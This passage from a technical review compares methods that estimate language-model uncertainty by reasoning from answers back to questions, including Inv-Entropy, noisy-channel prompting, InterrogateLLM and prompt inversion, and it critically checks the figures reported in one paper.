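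The forward and inverse scores performed equally well on TriviaQA, and the inverse score was ahead by 0.034 to 0.070 on the other datasets. No single difference is much larger than the margins of error, but much of that error should cancel out because both scores use the same questions. The inverse score was also ahead on TriviaQA, SciQ and MMLU with each of two other embedding models. Its advantage over this forward score is therefore probably real.

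The forward score's worse results do not show that reasoning from response to prompt is better in general, because a flaw in the score's formula could explain them without any asymmetry between prompts and responses. When all similarities are equal, the two scores are identical, because every prompt and every response has the same overall probability and Bayes' rule changes nothing. They differ only when some prompts or responses are more typical than others. Suppose all ten prompts have a similarity of 0.9 and one response differs from the other nine, with a similarity of 0.5 to them. The inverse score rises from 2.303 to 2.304, but the forward score falls to 2.297, because Bayes' rule gives the unusual response a low probability. The forward score therefore indicates more certainty when one response differs than when all ten agree.

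Another forward measure from the same framework, which uses only the largest of the probabilities P(yᵢ|xᵢ), sometimes did better than Inv-Entropy. With the smallest embedding model, it had an AUROC of 0.835 on TriviaQA and 0.704 on MMLU, against 0.792 and 0.689 for Inv-Entropy. With the entailment scores used in the main results, it had 0.723 and 0.585, well below Inv-Entropy.

The choice of similarity measure also affected Inv-Entropy's performance. On MMLU, its AUROC was 0.780 with entailment scores but 0.689 and 0.634 with the two embedding models. The wrong options in a multiple-choice question are often closely related to the right one, so their embeddings may be too similar to show that the answer has changed. But on SciQ, the larger embedding model did best, at 0.806. A user would need questions with known answers to choose a similarity measure.

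The experiments in the appendices do not measure the asymmetry in semantic variability either. Nine paraphrases of one question could not show the global half of the asymmetry, which concerns prompts with different meanings. The local half would be easier to examine because the software already computes all the similarities between prompts and between responses. Comparing their averages would take almost no extra work, though the two sets would first need a common scale.

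### The temperature test

Song and colleagues also introduce Temperature Sensitivity of Uncertainty (TSU), a way to test uncertainty scores without knowing the right answers. A higher temperature makes a model's output more random, so an uncertainty score should rise with it. TSU is the share of questions for which the score rises at every step through a list of temperatures. For example, TSU(0.3, 0.7, 1.0) counts a question only if its score is higher at 0.7 than at 0.3, and higher again at 1.0.

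If the order of the scores were random and there were no ties, TSU would be 50% with two temperatures, 17% with three and 4% with four. The following figures are for TriviaQA.

| Temperatures | Random order | Inv-Entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.7 | 50% | 52% | 12% |
| 1.0, 1.4 | 50% | 78% | 17% |
| 0.3, 1.4 | 50% | 93% | 26% |
| 0.3, 0.7, 1.0, 1.4 | 4% | 19% | 4% |

Inv-Entropy nearly always detected the large temperature change from 0.3 to 1.4, but it did no better than chance on the step from 0.3 to 0.7. Over all four temperatures, it had the highest or close to the highest TSU on every dataset except GSM8K, where it reached 31% and LUQ reached 37%.

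Semantic entropy falls below chance because TSU counts a tie as a failure. If all the responses have the same meaning at temperatures of both 0.3 and 1.4, semantic entropy is zero at both, which is a tie. Inv-Entropy rarely gives exact ties, since even small differences in wording change the similarities. Adding a tiny random number to semantic entropy would break its ties and raise its TSU considerably without making it any more informative.

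TSU mainly shows whether a score responds to random sampling. A score that equaled the temperature, regardless of the responses, would get 100%. The test doesn't show whether a score detects gaps in a model's knowledge, because changing the temperature doesn't change that knowledge. If a model almost always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a higher temperature may produce a few other answers. A score that responds to them passes the test but can still rate "Sydney" as one of the model's most certain answers.

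The temperature results help explain the strange performance of kernel language entropy (KLE), whose AUROC with GPT-3.5-Turbo was between 0.33 and 0.36 on all five datasets. On TriviaQA, KLE's AUROC fell from 0.333 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.155 at 1.4, while that of semantic entropy improved. Reversing the order of KLE's scores would turn 0.155 into 0.845, making it one of the best methods at that temperature. KLE is an entropy over responses, so its uncertainty score should rise with randomness, but it rose between 0.3 and 1.4 for only 1% of the questions. The simplest explanation is a reversed sign somewhere in the experiment, such as a step that treated KLE's confidence as uncertainty. If so, the reported results are not evidence that Inv-Entropy is better than KLE.

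### Checks on the reported figures

Song and colleagues report in their appendix that they sampled 1,000 questions from each dataset, but the results look as if they come from about a tenth of that number. Many of the TSU percentages for TriviaQA match whole-number fractions of 98, such as 66.33% (65/98), 77.55% (76/98) and 92.86% (91/98). The margins of error also suggest a smaller sample. For an AUROC of 0.788, the reported margin is 0.054. If a quarter of the answers were wrong, the standard error would be about 0.06 with 98 questions and about 0.02 with 1,000. With so few questions, chance could more easily explain the differences between the inverse and forward scores.

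The main comparison may also mix temperatures. Its TriviaQA figures for the competing methods match those listed elsewhere in the paper for a temperature of 0.3. The Inv-Entropy figures seem to come from 0.7, because the accompanying result for the smallest embedding model, 0.792, is close to the 0.795 listed for 0.7 and far from the 0.870 listed for 0.3. This did not necessarily favour Inv-Entropy, since with that embedding model it beat semantic entropy by more at 0.3 (0.870 to 0.579) than at 0.7 (0.795 to 0.679). At 1.4, its lead was smaller still (0.810 to 0.732), and LUQ scored slightly higher than both, at 0.817.

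The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are harder to accept. Inv-Entropy again beats the forward score on all five datasets, with AUROCs from 0.796 on TriviaQA to 0.582 on GSM8K. But its margins of error rise in almost equal steps across the five datasets (0.042, 0.061, 0.079, 0.099 and 0.118). Those for P(True), a method in which the model judges its own answer, fall almost as evenly, from 0.055 to 0.035. Five unrelated sets of questions would not normally produce such regular patterns, especially not in opposite directions for two methods tested on the same questions.

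The Llama results also include the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Song and colleagues first convert each method's scores to probabilities by fitting them to the outcomes. Even a useless method can then do no worse than predicting the average accuracy every time, which gives a Brier score of at most 0.25. They report 0.377, 0.476 and 0.558 on three of the datasets for the confidence that Llama stated in words. Those values are impossible unless they fitted the conversion on different questions, which the paper does not mention. The code is public, so other researchers can rerun the experiment. Until someone does, the GPT-3.5-Turbo results are the better evidence for the method.

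## Other methods that reason from the answer back to the question

Before Inv-Entropy, researchers had reasoned from a response back to its prompt in order to make chatbots less repetitive, classify text, detect false answers and recover hidden prompts.

### Chatbots that answered "I don't know"

Early neural chatbots often gave the same few replies to different messages. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained one on film subtitles and found that four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies. The chatbot chose replies with a high p(y|x), the probability of the reply y given the message x. This favoured stock phrases because "I don't know" fits most messages, while any specific reply is rare.

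Li and colleagues instead looked for the reply with the highest value of

log p(y|x) − λ log p(y)

where λ sets the penalty for replies that are common in general. At λ = 1, the score is the logarithm of p(y|x) / p(y). A reply that is equally likely after every message has a ratio of 1 and a score of zero. By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals p(x|y) / p(x), so it measures how much more likely the message becomes once someone has seen the reply. The mutual information between messages and replies is the average of this score over all pairs.

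Suppose the message is "What is your name?" and there are two candidate replies:

| Reply | p(y\|x) | p(y) | p(y\|x) / p(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 |
| "My name is John." | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 50 |

The generic reply is four times as likely as the specific one, but the specific one scores much higher after the correction. At λ = 0.5, the formula divides by the square root of p(y), which still gives the specific reply a higher score, 0.5 to 0.2.

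One version of the method used p(x|y) directly. A first model produced a long list of candidate replies, and a second model, trained to predict messages from replies, helped to rerank them. On Twitter conversations, this raised the number of distinct word pairs per word generated from 0.107 to 0.270. Human judges preferred the reranked replies by a small margin, though Li and colleagues had told them to favour specific replies. Reranking helped less on film dialogue, where most candidates were generic.

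The correction favours specific replies, whether or not they are true. The corrected chatbot, a program trained on film subtitles, has no age, but its top replies to "How old are you?" included "Twenty-eight", "Five" and "15". When a model lacks the answer to a factual question, "I don't know" is the best reply it can give, and this method would penalise that reply. *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (2024) applies the idea to newer models, choosing the best of several responses with a language model that works from response to query.

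### Noisy-channel prompting

Classification provides an early test of whether the inverse direction is more stable. A model reads a text such as "A three-hour cinema master class" and has to decide whether the review is positive or negative. The direct method compares the probabilities of "It was great" and "It was terrible" after the review. The noisy-channel method puts each label first and compares the probabilities of the review after it:

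P(label | text) ∝ P(text | label) × P(label)

In *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) treated all labels as equally likely, which removes the last factor. They tested GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model from OpenAI, on 11 datasets with four wordings of the labels. When they gave the model 16 worked examples, they also tried five sets of examples. The table shows the average accuracy, then the accuracy of the worst combination. The "corrected direct" method divides each label's probability by its probability after an empty input, much as Li and colleagues divided by p(y).

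| Method | No examples | 16 examples in one prompt | 16 examples in separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 43.5% / 34.9% | 38.5% / 29.1% | 41.4% / 31.4% |
| Corrected direct | 50.5% / 43.6% | 48.8% / 36.9% | 55.8% / 43.6% |
| Noisy channel | 52.0% / 47.0% | 58.9% / 50.8% | 57.3% / 49.8% |

The best noisy-channel result beat the best direct one by 3.1 points in average accuracy and 7.2 points in worst-case accuracy. The noisy-channel approach was more stable, but the corrected direct method had the highest best-case accuracy on most datasets. With much more training data, direct methods that adjusted some of the model's parameters overtook the noisy-channel approach.

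If the model's probabilities were fully consistent, and the empty input showed how common each label was, Bayes' rule would make the last two rows identical. The difference between them shows that GPT-2's probabilities depend on which text comes first. Much of the improvement over the plain direct method comes from correcting for common labels, which requires no reversal.

These results apply only partly to free-form answers. Min and colleagues varied the label wordings and the examples but did not paraphrase the text to be classified, so they did not measure prompt sensitivity in the sense used for questions. Free-form questions also lack a classifier's short list of labels, and some answers are far more common than others. Min and colleagues mention this second difficulty.

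The noisy-channel method compares several labels for the same text, so the text's length and rarity affect every label equally. An uncertainty score, however, has to compare different questions. A forty-word question has a tiny probability after any answer, right or wrong, so P(question | answer) would mostly reflect the question's length unless one also divided by P(question).

*CCQA* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing several solutions to the same question, all written by a small language model. If a clear majority of the solutions give the same answer, the method selects that answer. Otherwise, it generates a question from each solution and picks the solution whose question is most similar to the original. It does not indicate how far to trust the selected answer.

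### InterrogateLLM

Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, use reconstructed questions to detect false answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model some example questions with answers, followed by the new question, and record its answer.
2. Reverse the examples so that each answer comes before its question, and add the new answer at the end.
3. Have one or more models write the missing question, five times each, at gradually rising temperatures.
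4. Embed the original and reconstructed questions and average their cosine similarities. An average below 0.91 counts as a sign of a false answer.

The method was tested on three tasks: naming a film's cast from its title and year, naming a book's author and year of publication, and naming a country's capital. The models were GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama 2, all now old. The smaller Llama 2 gave a wrong cast for 87% of the films.

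The table compares AUROCs. SelfCheckGPT measures the spread of responses by sampling more answers and having GPT-3 judge whether they support the first one. The last column uses only the similarity between the original question and the answer, without reconstructing the question. GPT-3 made no mistakes on capitals, so it has no AUROC there.

| Model and task | Same model reconstructs | Three models reconstruct | SelfCheckGPT | Question–answer similarity |
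|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, films | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.782 | 0.709 |
| GPT-3, books | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.530 |
| Llama 2 7B, films | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.820 | 0.770 |
| Llama 2 7B, books | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.641 |
| Llama 2 7B, capitals | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.963 | 0.950 |
| Llama 2 13B, films | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.794 | 0.728 |
| Llama 2 13B, books | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.751 | 0.600 |
| Llama 2 13B, capitals | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.934 | 0.966 |

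When three models did the reconstruction, the method beat SelfCheckGPT on every film and book test. When only the model that gave the answer did it, the lead was smaller, and on books, reconstruction with Llama 2 7B did worse than SelfCheckGPT. Part of the method's success with Llama 2 therefore comes from using other models, including the more accurate GPT-3.

Yehuda and colleagues also report that SelfCheckGPT often missed false answers because the additional samples repeated the same mistake. Reconstruction can catch some of these errors. If a model always gives the cast of a different film, the question reconstructed from that cast may be about the other film. But the researchers also saw a model give a false answer and then reconstruct the original question from it. Using several models made this less common, though it would not help if all of them had learned the same false fact.

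#### A test on newer models

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) retested InterrogateLLM on eight open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 35B. For each model, InterrogateLLM's average AUROC over seven benchmarks was between 0.707 and 0.737, and it beat semantic entropy on every model by 0.005 to 0.022. The next table averages the results over the models.

| Benchmark | InterrogateLLM | Semantic entropy |
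|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.715 | 0.710 |
| CoQA (questions about passages) | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| HaluEval (false answers) | 0.719 | 0.702 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.730 | 0.721 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.694 | 0.657 |
| xLAM (agent tasks) | 0.742 | 0.730 |

InterrogateLLM's lead over semantic entropy was largest on programming. This is probably more because programs are hard to group by meaning, as semantic entropy requires, than because a long answer contains a lot of information about the task, since programming was also InterrogateLLM's own worst benchmark. On trivia and questions about passages, the two methods performed about equally. A detector that Deng and colleagues trained on labelled answers and internal states from other models did better than both, with averages of about 0.79 to 0.83.

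### Recovering the prompt itself

Language model inversion tries to recover a hidden prompt from a model's output. Its main uses are in security, such as testing whether a company's confidential instructions can leak. It also gives a rough idea of how much information about the prompt remains in a response.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to predict the prompt from the probabilities that Llama 2 assigned to every possible next token. The following results are for the chat version of Llama 2 7B on the same collection of instructions. The second and fourth are from *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025).

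| Information used | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| Text of one response | 0% |
| Text of many responses (a method called O2P) | 21% |
| Probabilities for one token | 23% |
| Probabilities for 64 successive tokens | 51% |

Token probabilities reveal more about the prompt than the response text does, because they include all the words the model could have used. This agrees with the finding that different prompts almost surely produce different internal states. Still, prompts reconstructed from the text of a single response had a token F1 score (a measure of shared tokens) of 65%.

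The details that determine whether an answer is right can be the hardest to recover. The method of Morris and colleagues reconstructed a question about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* from the next-token probabilities after a similar question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*. The two questions would probably have similar embeddings, although their answers could differ.

Recovery is also unreliable on other models and prompts. With the same settings, Nazir and colleagues recovered 45% of prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat and 33% from Llama 3 Instruct. Hidden system instructions were much harder to recover than user prompts. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) state that no existing method can reliably recover inputs from text or logits alone. Their search method recovers natural text of up to 17 tokens from logits, but it needs access to the model's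 parameters.

Recovering a prompt is easier with several responses. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who sees one response to another user's prompt from one who can query a service repeatedly to discover its system instructions. Someone measuring uncertainty can usually query the model repeatedly too, but already knows the prompt.

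#### Different prompts with similar responses

Suhail and colleagues trained a model to write text backwards, one token at a time, so that it could start from a response and generate the prompt that came before it. They report an "exact" score of 64.8% for prompts to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model. This cannot be the share of prompts recovered in full. Each fully recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100%, so the average token F1 would have been at least 64.8%, but it was 63.6%.

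In another test directly relevant to the asymmetry, they fed the reconstructed prompts back into Qwen3-0.6B and compared the new responses with the originals. The table gives average cosine similarities for their method (PTP), two versions of O2P with different amounts of training, and Reverse Prompt Engineering, which searches for a prompt that reproduces the response.

| Method | Similarity of prompts | Similarity of responses |
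|---|---|---|
| PTP | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| O2P, more training | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| O2P, less training | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Reverse Prompt Engineering | 0.65 | 0.89 |

The last row fits the global claim, since prompts unlike the originals got very similar responses. The third row is evidence against the local claim, because prompts close to the originals got noticeably different responses. Neither result is conclusive. The margins for Reverse Prompt Engineering are about 0.09, and the method searches specifically for prompts that get similar responses. The experiment also lacks the baselines and common scale required for such a comparison.

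### Short answers and answers that repeat the question

A correct answer can be hard to trace back to its question. Suppose a model correctly answers "Paris" when asked where the Louvre stands. InterrogateLLM might reconstruct this question once and "What is the capital of France?" four times. If the two questions have a similarity of 0.85, the average similarity is (1 + 4 × 0.85) / 5 = 0.88. This is below the threshold of 0.91, so the method flags the correct answer as false. Yehuda and colleagues list answers that fit many questions as a limitation of their method.

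The question behind a false answer can be easy to reconstruct. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" repeats most of the question, so any competent model would reconstruct it perfectly. Nazir and colleagues found that longer outputs make prompts easier to recover partly because models tend to repeat or paraphrase the prompt. This repetition makes errors harder to detect because it raises the similarity between the original and reconstructed questions for right and wrong answers alike. The method might detect the error from the bare answer "Sydney", which could lead to a question about Australia's largest city instead.

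Whether the question can be recovered from an answer matters more than the answer's length. Capitals worked well in the InterrogateLLM experiments because every example had the form "What is the capital of …?", so "Paris" could only lead to France. The format also determines which errors the method can detect. If a model names Vienna as Australia's capital, the reconstructed question will probably be about Austria, and the mismatch reveals the error. If it names Sydney, which is not the capital of any other country, the reconstructed question may well be about Australia, and the method would then miss the error.

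Working backward is especially difficult when the answer is a number. In *Reverse Question Answering* (2024), models had to write a question whose only possible answer was a given number, such as 488. For 488, GPT-4 proposed "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?", but that sum is 77. Models often answered their own faulty questions correctly, and Claude Opus did so in 33% of cases. A failed reconstruction may therefore come from an error in writing the question, even when the model can answer the question it wrote.

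Reconstruction works best for answers with several specific details that do not repeat the question, such as a film's cast, a program or a worked solution. It works poorly for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, because thousands of them share the same answer. It can also miss a partial error in a detailed answer. Yehuda and colleagues counted a model's cast list as false if the names it shared with the true cast made up less than 80% of the distinct names across both lists. If a model names eight of a film's ten actors and adds two wrong ones, the share is 8/12, or 67%, so the list counts as false, but the eight correct names are probably enough to identify the film.

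Deng and colleagues count "I don't know" as a truthful response, but InterrogateLLM would probably flag it as false because it contains nothing from which to reconstruct the question.
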